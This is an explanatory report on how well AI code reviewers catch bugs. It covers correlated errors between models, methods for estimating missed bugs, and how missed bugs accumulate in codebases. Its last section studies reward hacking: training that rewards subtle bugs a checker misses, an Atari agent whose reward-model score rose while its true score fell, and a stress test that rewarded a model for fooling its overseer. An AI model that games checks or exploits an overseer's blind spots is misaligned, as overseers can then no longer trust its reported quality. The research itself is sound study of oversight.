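Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct. All nine gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. This bias would lead a checking assistant to make false acceptances, and a checker from a different company would still have it if the two models were similar enough.

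These findings are correlations, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice tests, which are very different from searching code for bugs. The models are also older than today's reviewers.

### How many checkers a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned the same kind of correlation into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average pairwise correlation φ̄ between their errors, then

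effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) φ̄)

Kohli tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8 percent.

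This is too pessimistic a guide to bug reports, because a team doesn't have to take a vote. If only one of nine assistants reports a bug, a person can check the report and confirm it, so the team needs to know how often all nine fail. In Kohli's data, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. At least one model was right on the other 949, while the best single model was right on 718.

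So pooling nine reviewers could catch many more bugs than their majority vote suggests, but all nine would still miss some of the same bugs, which the simple formula doesn't account for. The figure of 949 also overstates the panel's ability, since there were only three possible answers and a model could be right by luck. A code reviewer is unlikely to describe a subtle bug correctly by guessing.

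### Reviewers from the same family as the author

Teams often use the same model, or a related one, to write code and to review it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model would find different errors. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, ten of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude reviewed each piece in a fresh session, and so did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

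Song measured overlap as the number of errors both reviews found, divided by the number at least one review found. Two sessions of Claude overlapped by 52.2 percent, while sessions of different models overlapped by between 37 and 46 percent. One Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7 percent.

The gain may have come partly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. The smallest Gemini model scored no higher than Claude did on its own work, so using a different model was not enough to improve the score. The comparison with Claude is also less secure because Song found problems in the records of some Claude sessions and excluded one run of uncertain origin.

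*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) separates these explanations a little better, because Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each reviewed both their own code and the other's. The reviews led to revised code, so the researchers could count how often a review fixed a failing draft and how often it broke a working one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
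| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 |

The best and the worst results both came from mixed pairs. If a fresh perspective were the main benefit, both mixed pairs should have beaten both same-model pairs. Claude wrote the stronger drafts, which left less to fix, and a review by Codex made them worse overall. A team would probably do better choosing the strongest available reviewer than insisting on one from another company.

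OpenAI's reviewer had lower recall on code written by Codex than on code written by people. This is still some reason to worry about a model reviewing its own code, though Codex's code may just be harder to check.

A small set of experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) suggests that reviewers miss some bugs every time because recognising them takes specialist knowledge that the code doesn't contain. Claude caught five ordinary bugs in Claude-written code on every run, but when a bug required such knowledge, detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the function. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate (estimate a value between two known ones). In all five runs, Claude complained about an assumption that the data was sorted but declared the implementation correct.

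The researchers then tried four models from three families without giving them the specification, and detection still ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Adding a model from another family helped with some of the bugs. But if the correct rule appears only in a document that no reviewer has read, giving the reviewers that document should help more than adding another reviewer.

### What extra AI reviews buy

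Yang and colleagues tried several ways of using more than one agent on CRBugBench. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed each change five times, and another agent merged the reviews into a single list. Recall rose by about 4.7 percentage points, at 5.55 times the cost. They also tried three reviews, either all from GPT-5.6 Sol or one each from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Setup | Recall, bugs found before merging | Recall, bugs found after merging | Average cost |
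|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| Three reviews, same model | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| Three reviews, different models | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |
| Five reviews, same model | 70.4% | 53.6% | $9.77 |
| One review, comprehensive prompt | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |

A single review caught 57.3 percent of the bugs on average. Merging the lists from five such reviews raised this to 62.0 percent, far below the 98.6 percent expected if the reviews had missed bugs independently. Asking one agent for a more comprehensive list did slightly better than the five reviews combined, for less than a fifth of the price.

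Correlated misses explain only part of the shortfall. The merged lists averaged about four findings, only one more than a single review, so the merging agent must have combined or dropped many of the findings it received. Some of the dropped findings may have been real bugs. A team that kept every finding would probably catch more bugs, but it would also have to check the false alarms from all five reviews.

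Pooling three different models did no better than pooling three reviews from one model. This seems to conflict with Song's result, but the tests differ in who wrote the work under review, which might matter. Claude wrote all the work that Song tested, so a Claude reviewer was checking Claude's own output. Most of the reviewers in CRBugBench were checking code written by people, or at least by some other system. Switching models may help mainly when the reviewer would otherwise be checking its own work, though neither study tested this directly.

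### Planting bugs to measure recall

Adding checkers always leaves the question of how many bugs they all missed. One way to estimate this is to plant some. If developers insert S seeded bugs and the checkers find s of them, estimated recall is s/S. If the checkers also find n real bugs, then

estimated real bugs = n × S / s

Suppose a team inserts 20 bugs, and its checkers find 14 of them along with 21 real ones. Recall is about 70 percent, which suggests 30 real bugs in total, with 9 still in the code. This estimate is rough because the team inserted only 20 bugs. Finding 14 of 20 is compatible with a true recall of 48 to 86 percent, so between 4 and 23 real bugs could remain.

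A bigger sample reduces that uncertainty, but if the seeded bugs are unlike the real ones, it only makes the team more confident in the wrong answer. If the checkers find 70 percent of the seeded bugs but only 50 percent of the real ones, there are 42 real bugs, and 21 remain instead of nine.

In his 2023 talk, Leike recommended a trial based on planted flaws, and said it was the one idea he most wanted the audience to remember. Someone adds a flaw to a real answer from an AI system. Evaluators then see either the original or the altered version, some with an assistant's help and some without. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can count how often evaluators find it, even on tasks too hard for anyone to evaluate reliably.

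An audience member objected that people or assistants might learn to detect the alteration instead of the flaw. Leike agreed that the flaws should come from "a natural distribution" and that this could be hard to arrange. If an AI system plants the flaws, an assistant may recognise the kind of mistakes such a system tends to write on request. Another listener noticed that evaluators in the summary experiment seemed to find planted flaws more easily than those in the AI's own summaries, and Leike acknowledged that people may plant flaws that "are not actually difficult to find".

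Leike returned to the problem in his 2024 talk when he described the tests of CriticGPT. The critic got much better at finding planted bugs, but he noted that it had trained on the same kind of bug, so "of course they're gonna do well." He considered another experiment the real test. People judged whether a model's solutions were right without running the code, and the researchers checked their judgements against test cases. The mistakes in these solutions were the model's own. People did better on average with the critic's help, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

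Planted bugs can also be harder to spot than natural ones, as they were on average in the CriticGPT tests, and a recall estimate based on them could then be too low. Leike proposed training models to plant flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible. This is a sensible way to test how well a checker detects sabotage, but it is little help in estimating how many ordinary bugs the checker misses.

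Developers can get more natural seeds by putting real bugs back. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers reinserted 15 to 29 real defects into each of four requirements documents. People had made these mistakes while writing the document or had discovered them later in development. A team could do the same with bugs that its coding agent had made and someone had caught. But because somebody managed to find all of these bugs, recall on them may still be higher than recall on bugs nobody has found.

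### Estimating the total from the overlap

The other method needs no planted bugs. Biologists use it to count animals they can't see all at once. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If half is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

In code review, two checkers take the place of the two catches. Suppose the first finds n₁ bugs, the second finds n₂, and m of them are the same. The second checker found m of the first checker's n₁ bugs, so its recall is about m/n₁. If it has the same recall on all the bugs, then n₂ is that share of the total, and

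estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, if one checker finds 40 bugs, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Between them they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different bugs, so about 10 remain unseen. A common variant for small samples, the Chapman estimate, is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the number of bugs each checker found and m is the number found by both. It gives 59.5 here, and it still gives an answer when the lists don't overlap.

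The method, called capture-recapture, depends on independence in the same way as the formula for joint recall. In the example, the second checker found half of the bugs on the first checker's list, and the formula assumes that it also found half of the bugs the first checker missed. If q is its true recall on those missed bugs, the total is n₁ + (n₂ − m)/q. The same 40, 30 and 20 bugs are compatible with very different totals:

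| Second checker's recall on bugs the first missed | True total | Bugs neither found |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 60 | 10 |
| 25% | 80 | 30 |
| 10% | 140 | 90 |

The two lists don't contain enough information to distinguish these cases. If the checkers tend to miss the same bugs, q is lower than the formula assumes and the estimate is too low.

CRBugBench has a known total of 1,000 bugs, so it can be used to measure the formula's error. Human reviewers caught 500 of the bugs, Opus 5 caught 719, and both caught 398. The formula therefore estimates a total of 500 × 719 / 398 = 903. Together, the reviewers and Opus 5 found 821 different bugs, so the formula predicts that they missed 82, but they actually missed 179. A correlation of only 0.17 between their catches was enough to make the estimate of missed bugs less than half the true number. The estimate would probably be less accurate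 for pairs of checkers that are more alike.

### What software inspectors learned

Researchers have long tried this on human reviewers. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* traces the method's use in software inspection to 1992. An inspection is a formal review of a document or program by several people, and the estimate of missed defects was meant to help a team decide whether to inspect it again (*A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*). The early work by Eick and colleagues used 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects, so it couldn't show whether the estimates were right.

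Later studies tested the method on known defects. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and that it substantially underestimated the number of defects. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found underestimates, because software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions.

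More elaborate versions allow some defects to be harder to find than others. Most of the studies in Ahrefors and colleagues' review recommended one of these, the jackknife. In its simplest form, it takes the number of defects found and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that only one of the k inspectors reported. In the example above, 30 of the 50 bugs appear on only one list, so the estimate is 50 + 30/2 = 65. If the true total is 80, that is only slightly better than the estimate of 60. Two lists provide too little information to measure how much the difficulty varies.

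A team might instead correct the estimate using the errors in its past estimates. Wohlin and colleagues reported that a correction based on experience, combined with filtering the defects, improved the results. But *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) describes theoretical limits to calibrating estimates from the errors in other inspections, and its data confirmed those limits. Such a correction works only if the overlap is biased by a similar amount each time, which seems unlikely when a team changes its AI reviewer every few months.

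### Using AI reviewers as the two lists

Hiring a fourth inspector for every document was expensive, but running an AI reviewer four times costs a few dollars. Four runs of one model aren't equivalent to four independent inspectors, though, because a bug the model can never recognise won't appear on any list, however many times it runs. At best, repeated runs can be used to estimate how many bugs that model could find if it kept trying.

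The counts also depend on how one decides whether two reports describe the same bug. Reviewers often name the right file but the wrong problem, so two reports about one function may not describe the same bug. Treating one bug as two makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high, while merging two different bugs has the opposite effect. False alarms also inflate the estimate because they usually appear on only one list, so someone should confirm the reports before counting them.

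Specialised checkers can also make the estimate too high. If one looks only for security flaws and the other only for usability problems, their lists may not overlap at all, even if each finds nearly everything in its own area. With two general-purpose reviewers, the estimate is more likely to be too low.

For those reviewers, the estimate is best read as a rough minimum. If the estimate is 30 remaining bugs, the team has a good reason to keep looking. A low estimate is much less informative, because two runs of the same model might report exactly the same 20 bugs. The estimated total would then be 20 × 20 / 20 = 20, which implies zero unseen bugs, however many the model is unable to recognise.

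## How missed bugs build up in a codebase

AI reviewers can miss a smaller share of bugs each year and still miss a larger number, because the number also depends on how many bugs there are to find. If a set of changes contains N bugs and the checkers have recall r, then on average

missed bugs = N × (1 − r)

If an AI checking assistant with recall r catches each bug independently, the chance that it catches all N bugs in a codebase is r to the power N. With ten bugs and 72 percent recall, it misses 2.8 on average, and the chance that it catches all ten is 0.72¹⁰, or about 4 percent.

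### The break-even point

When the best recall in Yang and colleagues' tests rose from 47.7 to 71.9 percent, the share of bugs missed fell from 52.3 to 28.1 percent, a drop of about 46 percent. The number missed still rises if the number of bugs submitted for review grows by more than

(1 − 0.477) / (1 − 0.719) = 1.86 times

With the older model, a team that submits 100 bugs misses 52. With the newer one, the team misses 28 if it still submits 100, 52 if it submits 186, and 84 if it submits 300.

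The break-even point is lower for a developer who reads only the first finding in each review. For that developer, recall rose from 36 to 42 percent, so growth by a factor of 1.1 cancels the gain.

A team can also lose the benefit of a better model by using it to replace a person. Suppose a person who catches half of all bugs works alongside the older model. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.5 × 0.523, or 26 percent. The newer model alone misses 28 percent. Correlated misses would raise the 26 percent somewhat, so the two arrangements are about equally good, and a team that switched would gain little or no recall from five months of progress.

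### When the number levels off

Missed bugs don't all stay in the code. Users report some, and developers come across others. Let B(t) be the number of missed bugs in the code in week t, E the number of new ones each week, and d the share of old ones that people find and fix each week. Then

B(t+1) = (1 − d) × B(t) + E

Suppose a new codebase gains five missed bugs a week and developers fix 10 percent of the existing ones. It has 5 after one week, 9.5 after two and about 13.6 after three. Growth slows because 10 percent of a larger number is more fixes. It stops when fixes match arrivals, so that dB = E, which gives

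B = E / d = 5 / 0.10 = 50

The number of missed bugs in the codebase levels off at about 50, and it reaches half that in about seven weeks. Each missed bug lasts ten weeks on average.

The table shows what happens under other assumptions. All the numbers are illustrations, and each codebase starts with no missed bugs.

| Assumption | After one year | After two years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 new misses a week, 10% of old ones fixed | 50 | 50 | Stays level |
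| 10 new misses a week | 100 | 100 | Stays level |
| 5 a week, but developers can fix at most 4 a week | 77 | 129 | Grows by 1 a week |
| 5 a week, but nobody ever finds one in five | 92 | 144 | Grows by 1 a week |
| New misses start at 5 a week and grow 2% a week | 117 | 327 | Grows 2% a week |

The number of missed bugs stays bounded if E stays below some ceiling and every bug has at least some minimum chance of being found and fixed each week. A better reviewer lowers E, but it can't keep the number bounded if some bugs are never found or the volume of code grows faster than recall improves.

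Fixes can also add bugs. If every fifth fix introduces a new missed bug, the level in the first row rises from 50 to about 63.

### How fast the volume is growing

The code-hosting site GitHub recorded 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the year to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). A year earlier, GitHub's annual review, *Octoverse*, reported an average of 43.2 million a month, or about 518 million a year, so the newer figure is about 2.5 times as high.

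AI agents account for much of the recent growth. They wrote the first draft of 17 percent of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40 percent (110 million) in September.

Growth of 2.5 times is well above the break-even point of 1.86. Even if every project had switched from the older model to the newer one, bugs per pull request would have had to fall by about a quarter to keep the number of missed bugs flat. But these totals cover the whole site, including many new projects, so they don't show how fast any one codebase is changing.

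*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and it labelled about 90 percent of them as AI-written. The median pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines.

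If bugs increased only in proportion to pull requests, a reviewer that started at 47.7 percent recall would have to reach 83 percent to keep the number of missed bugs constant. Most companies probably need less than that, because the company that He and colleagues studied put no limit on spending on AI tools, and they regard its gains as an upper bound.

### Less human review per change

The number of people reviewing code at the company grew only 1.5 times, so each handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received any written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that got an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company was partly replacing human reviewers with AI, and better recall helps least in that case.

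Pull requests labelled as AI-written also spent about 20 percent more time between the first human review and merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues attribute the delay to overloaded reviewers. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose 91 percent in teams that used AI heavily. Longer review times don't necessarily mean more careful reviews, because they include time spent waiting for a reviewer.

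Human review of agent-written code may be increasing in open-source projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. But in 40.1 percent of cases, the only person who examined the agent's work was the developer who started it. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5 percent. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

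### Bugs per change

Two studies of open-source projects, both using data from 2025, disagree about whether agents' changes contain more bugs than people's.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) paired each merged change with bug fixes made to the same files over the next 30 days, then checked whether each fix corrected something the change had introduced. Two people labelled a sample of the pairs, and a language model labelled the rest. Of 2,012 agent-written changes, 3.68 percent needed such a fix, compared with 2.34 percent of 4,063 human-written ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes, though the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.10 to 2.39.

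*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from Python projects. It used the SZZ algorithm to trace bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs. Agents' changes were slightly less likely to have introduced a bug, but most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

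The first study is more convincing on this point because it checked whether each fix belonged to the earlier change. The second study counted as a bug fix any change whose description contained a word such as "fix" or "resolve", then relied on SZZ, which also makes many mistakes. Errors like these tend to hide real differences. Developers in the second study also used agents mostly for routine work such as documentation, dependencies and tests, so easier tasks could explain the agents' slightly better record.

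The first study has a weakness too, because it can count only bugs that somebody found. For 69.6 percent of the fixes, the author was the agent that wrote the faulty change. If agents return to their own work sooner than people do, some of the extra fixes reflect faster repair rather than more bugs.

Neither result is good evidence for the roughly one-quarter fall needed to offset GitHub's growth. Newer agents may write better code than those of 2025, but in some workplaces they also write larger changes. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 bug fixes by five agents and found that most of the differences between the agents' numbers of code problems disappeared after adjusting for how much code they had changed, which suggests that size matters. If bug counts track lines changed more closely than pull requests, counting pull requests understates the growth at the company He and colleagues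 studied, where lines changed per developer rose faster.

### Evidence from after the merge

Researchers can't count missed bugs directly, so they count fixes. In the model above, the number of fixes each week is d × B. If fixes decline, either there are fewer missed bugs (B) or people are finding a smaller share of them (d).

The main report against accumulation comes from OpenAI, where Trębacz and colleagues have seen fewer merged changes later need bug fixes. They take this as a sign that fewer bugs are escaping review, which is plausible because the company's AI reviewer does catch real problems. If d hasn't changed, fewer fixes over a long period do mean fewer new misses. But the team gives no figure or comparison group, and it built the reviewer itself. Developers who trust the reviewer may also look less hard for bugs in code it has passed, which would lower d and reduce the number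 of fixes even if just as many bugs were escaping review.

He and colleagues also found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly across the company. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix within one or two weeks than to open a new feature. But reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold at the level of AI use in April 2026, while pull requests rose 1.8-fold. The work of keeping the code sound grows with the number of reverts, even when their rate falls. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems.

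Developers may offset the increase in missed bugs by fixing more of them later. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. If many of these removed old bugs, d may have gone up, but the data don't separate fixes to old bugs from fixes to new AI-written code. AI systems that search finished code, like the one that found hundreds of bugs in SharePoint, could raise d further.

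Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives much worse figures. The company, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reports that bugs per developer were up 54 percent in its 2026 data, compared with 9 percent in 2025, and that incidents per pull request were up 242.7 percent. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the steady revert rate at the company He and colleagues studied. Vendors choose their own customers and definitions, so He and colleagues' study deserves more weight, even though it covers only one company. The direction of Faros AI's figures has some independent support from cusy's *DORA Report 2025*, which summarizes a large survey of software teams and reports that teams that use more AI deliver software faster but less stably.

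### Problems that stay for months

Reverts and early fixes are weak evidence about long-lived bugs, which are the ones that accumulate. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study, half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed problems for longer. They examined 302,579 AI-written commits (saved changes to the code) from 6,299 open-source projects. They used static analysis, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, to compare the files before and after each commit, and found 484,366 new problems. They then checked whether each problem was still in the latest version of the project.

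About 22.7 percent of the trackable problems remained in the code. The number still present rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. Much of that rise reflects an increase in AI-written code, since nearly half of the commits were less than three months old.

Of the problems more than nine months old, 22.8 percent were still there, about the same as the 21.3 percent of those less than three months old. If developers removed 10 percent of the remaining problems each week, fewer than 2 percent would survive for nine months. Developers seem to remove most problems quickly and then rarely touch the rest. That looks more like the row of the table in which one missed bug in five is never found than the row that levels off at 50.

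This is only a rough guide to missed bugs. The older and newer problems come from different commits, so the comparison doesn't follow one group over time. About 89 percent of the problems were code smells, patterns that make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it behave wrongly. Developers may have seen many of these and left them alone. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 14 percent weren't real problems. Liu and colleagues also had no human-written code for comparison, so they can't show that AI-written code is worse in this respect.

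Leftover problems don't always make later work harder. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) cites an experiment with 151 professional developers, in which new developers extended code that others had written with or without AI help. The two kinds of code showed no significant difference in maintainability.

### Why severity matters more than the number

A count of missed bugs gives a misaligned button the same weight as a flaw that exposes every customer's password. A better measure multiplies the chance that each bug causes trouble by the loss if it does, then adds up the results. Suppose that 45 of the 50 missed bugs in the first example have an expected loss of one hour each, and the other five have an expected loss of 100 hours each. The total is 545 hours. Removing all 45 minor bugs would reduce it by about 8 percent, while removing one severe bug would reduce it by about 18 percent.

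Severe bugs can also accumulate at a different rate from minor ones. A bug that crashes a program on startup gets fixed within days, because nobody can ignore it. A security hole may cause no visible failure until someone attacks it. If a codebase gains one such hole every two weeks and people find and fix 1 percent of the existing ones each week, the number eventually levels off at 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. A codebase that gains five bugs a week, ten times as many, also levels off at 50 if people fix 10 percent of the existing ones each week.

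Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers catch severe bugs more often than minor ones, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that the severe bugs they miss get fixed quickly. In Liu and colleagues' data, AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they added (432,748). But they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed, and also added more errors that could make a program fail. The total number of problems could therefore look almost stable while the more serious kinds increased.

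How long problems lasted varied widely, even among the examples Liu and colleagues examined closely. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, the coding agent Devin used a variable that didn't exist, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days. In December 2024, Devin wrote a web request with no time limit in another project, so the program could wait forever if the other server didn't respond. That problem was still in the code when the researchers checked the latest version.

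A missed bug can also become more severe after the merge. In one of the study's examples, GitHub Copilot wrote a command in a way that would let an attacker run their own commands if user input reached it. The command was fixed text, so nobody could exploit it at the time, and a later commit removed the risk. If the command had stayed as it was, a developer could have made it dangerous months later by adding a feature that passed user input to it. The reviewer of that feature would have had to notice a problem in code outside the change, where AI reviewers are most likely to miss one.

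## What training on incomplete checks teaches the next model

When an incomplete check misses a bug, the bug stays in one codebase. But if developers train a model on that check, the check's gaps can affect all the code the model writes afterwards.

The calculations so far treated each missed bug as bad luck. In training, however, the check's result becomes the reward. Training then makes the bugs that the check finds rarer, but it doesn't discourage the ones that the check misses, because they don't lower the reward. Some may even raise it. For example, code that skips a difficult case can pass more easily than code that tries to handle it and gets a detail wrong.

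### How a missed bug earns a reward

In a common training method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same task. Each gets a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

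Suppose a model writes eight programs. Three are correct, one has a bug that the check misses, and four have bugs that the check catches. Half of the programs pass, so each passing program has an advantage of +1, and training reinforces the faulty one as much as each correct one. On a harder task, the faulty program might be the only one to pass. Its advantage would then be about 2.6, and training would reinforce only code that doesn't work.

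Random misses do surprisingly little damage. If a check accepts a share a of wrong programs and rejects a share b of correct ones, a correct program earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, J is 0.6 instead of 1. The reward still favours correct code, but the model learns more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in training checks. In one, a model's score on a maths test rose from about 5 to 72 percent even though the researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 76 percent. Another model collapsed when they reversed only 30 percent, so tolerance for wrong rewards varies between models.

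Real checks miss some kinds of bug far more often than others. Suppose a program gets a reward of 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails, and the check catches 90 percent of obvious bugs and 30 percent of subtle ones, with no false alarms. The average reward is then 0.1 for a program with one obvious bug, 0.7 for a program with one subtle bug, and 1 for a correct program. Replacing the obvious bug with a subtle one adds 0.6, while fixing the subtle one adds only another 0.3. Correct code still scores best, but where it is hard to write, most of the reward comes from removing bugs that the check usually catches.

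### Fewer reports and worse code

Suppose a model's code has ten obvious bugs and ten subtle ones, and the checking assistant has the same recall as before, 0.9 for obvious bugs and 0.3 for subtle ones. It reports 9 + 3 = 12 bugs and misses eight. Developers then train the model against the assistant's reports. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| | Obvious bugs | Subtle bugs | Reported | Missed |
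|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Subtle bugs replace obvious ones | 2 | 18 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Only obvious bugs become rarer | 2 | 10 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Both kinds become rarer | 2 | 6 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

In the first outcome, the reports get shorter and the code gets worse. A developer who sees only that the number of reports fell from 12 to about seven would take this as progress.

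This outcome depends on the model shifting its effort, so that each obvious bug it avoids is replaced by a subtle one. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for such a shift, based on a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that people with several duties move effort from hard-to-measure duties to easy-to-measure ones. But a language model may not have a fixed amount of effort to divide. Learning to write better code could well reduce both kinds of bug, so fewer would get past the checks.

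Even a partial shift toward subtle bugs can do harm. Each extra subtle bug adds 0.7 missed bugs on average, while removing an obvious bug subtracts only 0.1, so one new subtle bug cancels the benefit of removing seven obvious ones. If the code has eight fewer obvious bugs but two more subtle ones, it will have more missed bugs on average than before.

The assistant's recall also falls in all three cases, from 60 percent to 36, 40 and 45 percent. Recall measured on the old model's code overstates the share of bugs the assistant will catch in the new model's code, even when training improves the code.

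### Rising scores with falling quality

Reward hacking means scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure. In 2018, Leike and colleagues cited an early example from work by Ibarz and others on Atari games. The researchers trained a reward model on human feedback, froze it, and trained a new agent to maximise its scores. The agent's reward model score kept rising while its actual game score fell sharply. The researchers could see this only because Atari games have a built-in score, which codebases lack.

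A later experiment on oversight used a simplified version of the word game Codenames to test how much a critic helps. A small language model, Llama 2 7B, gave a clue, and a fixed program guessed the words most similar to the clue until it hit a forbidden one. The true score was the number of good words guessed before the forbidden one. A simulated overseer estimated this score, and its estimate became the model's reward. In some versions the overseer ignored two of the four forbidden words, so it sometimes overestimated the score.

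As a stress test, the researchers also trained some models with an extra reward for fooling the overseer. If a model does well even when rewarded for exploiting the overseer's blind spots, the oversight is probably robust.

| Oversight | True score, ordinary training | True score, extra reward for fooling the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer with no flaws | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Overseer ignores two forbidden words | 2.78 | 1.73 |
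| The same overseer, helped by a critic | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Overseer misjudges two forbidden words, helped by a critic | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Without a critic, the overseer that ignored two words estimated the scores at 4.22 and 4.00. The extra reward cut real performance by more than a third but barely changed the overseer's estimate.

The critic was a second model, trained alongside the first, that pointed out forbidden words the program might guess too early. With its help, the extra reward did almost no damage, even though the overseer's verdicts were still right only 91 percent of the time. This is good evidence that an imperfect assistant can make training much safer. The critic helped less when the overseer misjudged words even after the critic pointed them out.

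However, the critic in this game had an easier task than a code checker, because it had to consider only four forbidden words, not a whole codebase. The experiment also didn't include a critic that never mentions certain kinds of forbidden word, which would be the closest equivalent to a checking assistant with gaps.

### Which gaps training exploits

The harm from a gap depends less on how often the check is wrong than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) distinguishes two bad outcomes when a check wrongly accepts answers with some easily learned feature. Progress may plateau if the feature doesn't interfere with doing the task properly. If it does, training can reward the feature at the expense of the real skill until performance collapses.

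Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic tests in which the check accepted any answer containing a certain word. Accuracy ended at 0.6 percent with one word and levelled off at 64.3 percent with another, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct check. When the check made this error only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how much more reward the word earned than an ordinary answer, and on how often the model produced it before training. A rare flaw that always passes can therefore matter more than a common one that passes occasionally, provided the model sometimes produces it.

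These errors were artificial and may be much easier to exploit than the gaps in an ordinary set of tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best counter-evidence. Zhang trained small coding models on short Python tasks with two sets of tests. The original set averaged about three tests per task and let some wrong programs through, while the stricter set averaged about 105. Everything else was the same, including the tasks and the amount of training.

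In the main experiment, training on weaker tests inflated the model's reward but barely harmed what it learned. The model earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the one trained on stricter tests. When Zhang used the stricter tests to score both models on tasks kept out of training, it was 0.20 points behind, and a true gap above 0.75 points was unlikely.

Training with the weaker tests rewarded some bad code. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that passed the weaker tests but failed the stricter ones, and judged about 48 percent to be wrong. In many of the rest, the stricter tests were at fault. In about 12 percent of the groups where at least one program passed the weaker tests, none of the passing programs also passed the stricter tests, so training rewarded only programs that the stricter tests rejected.

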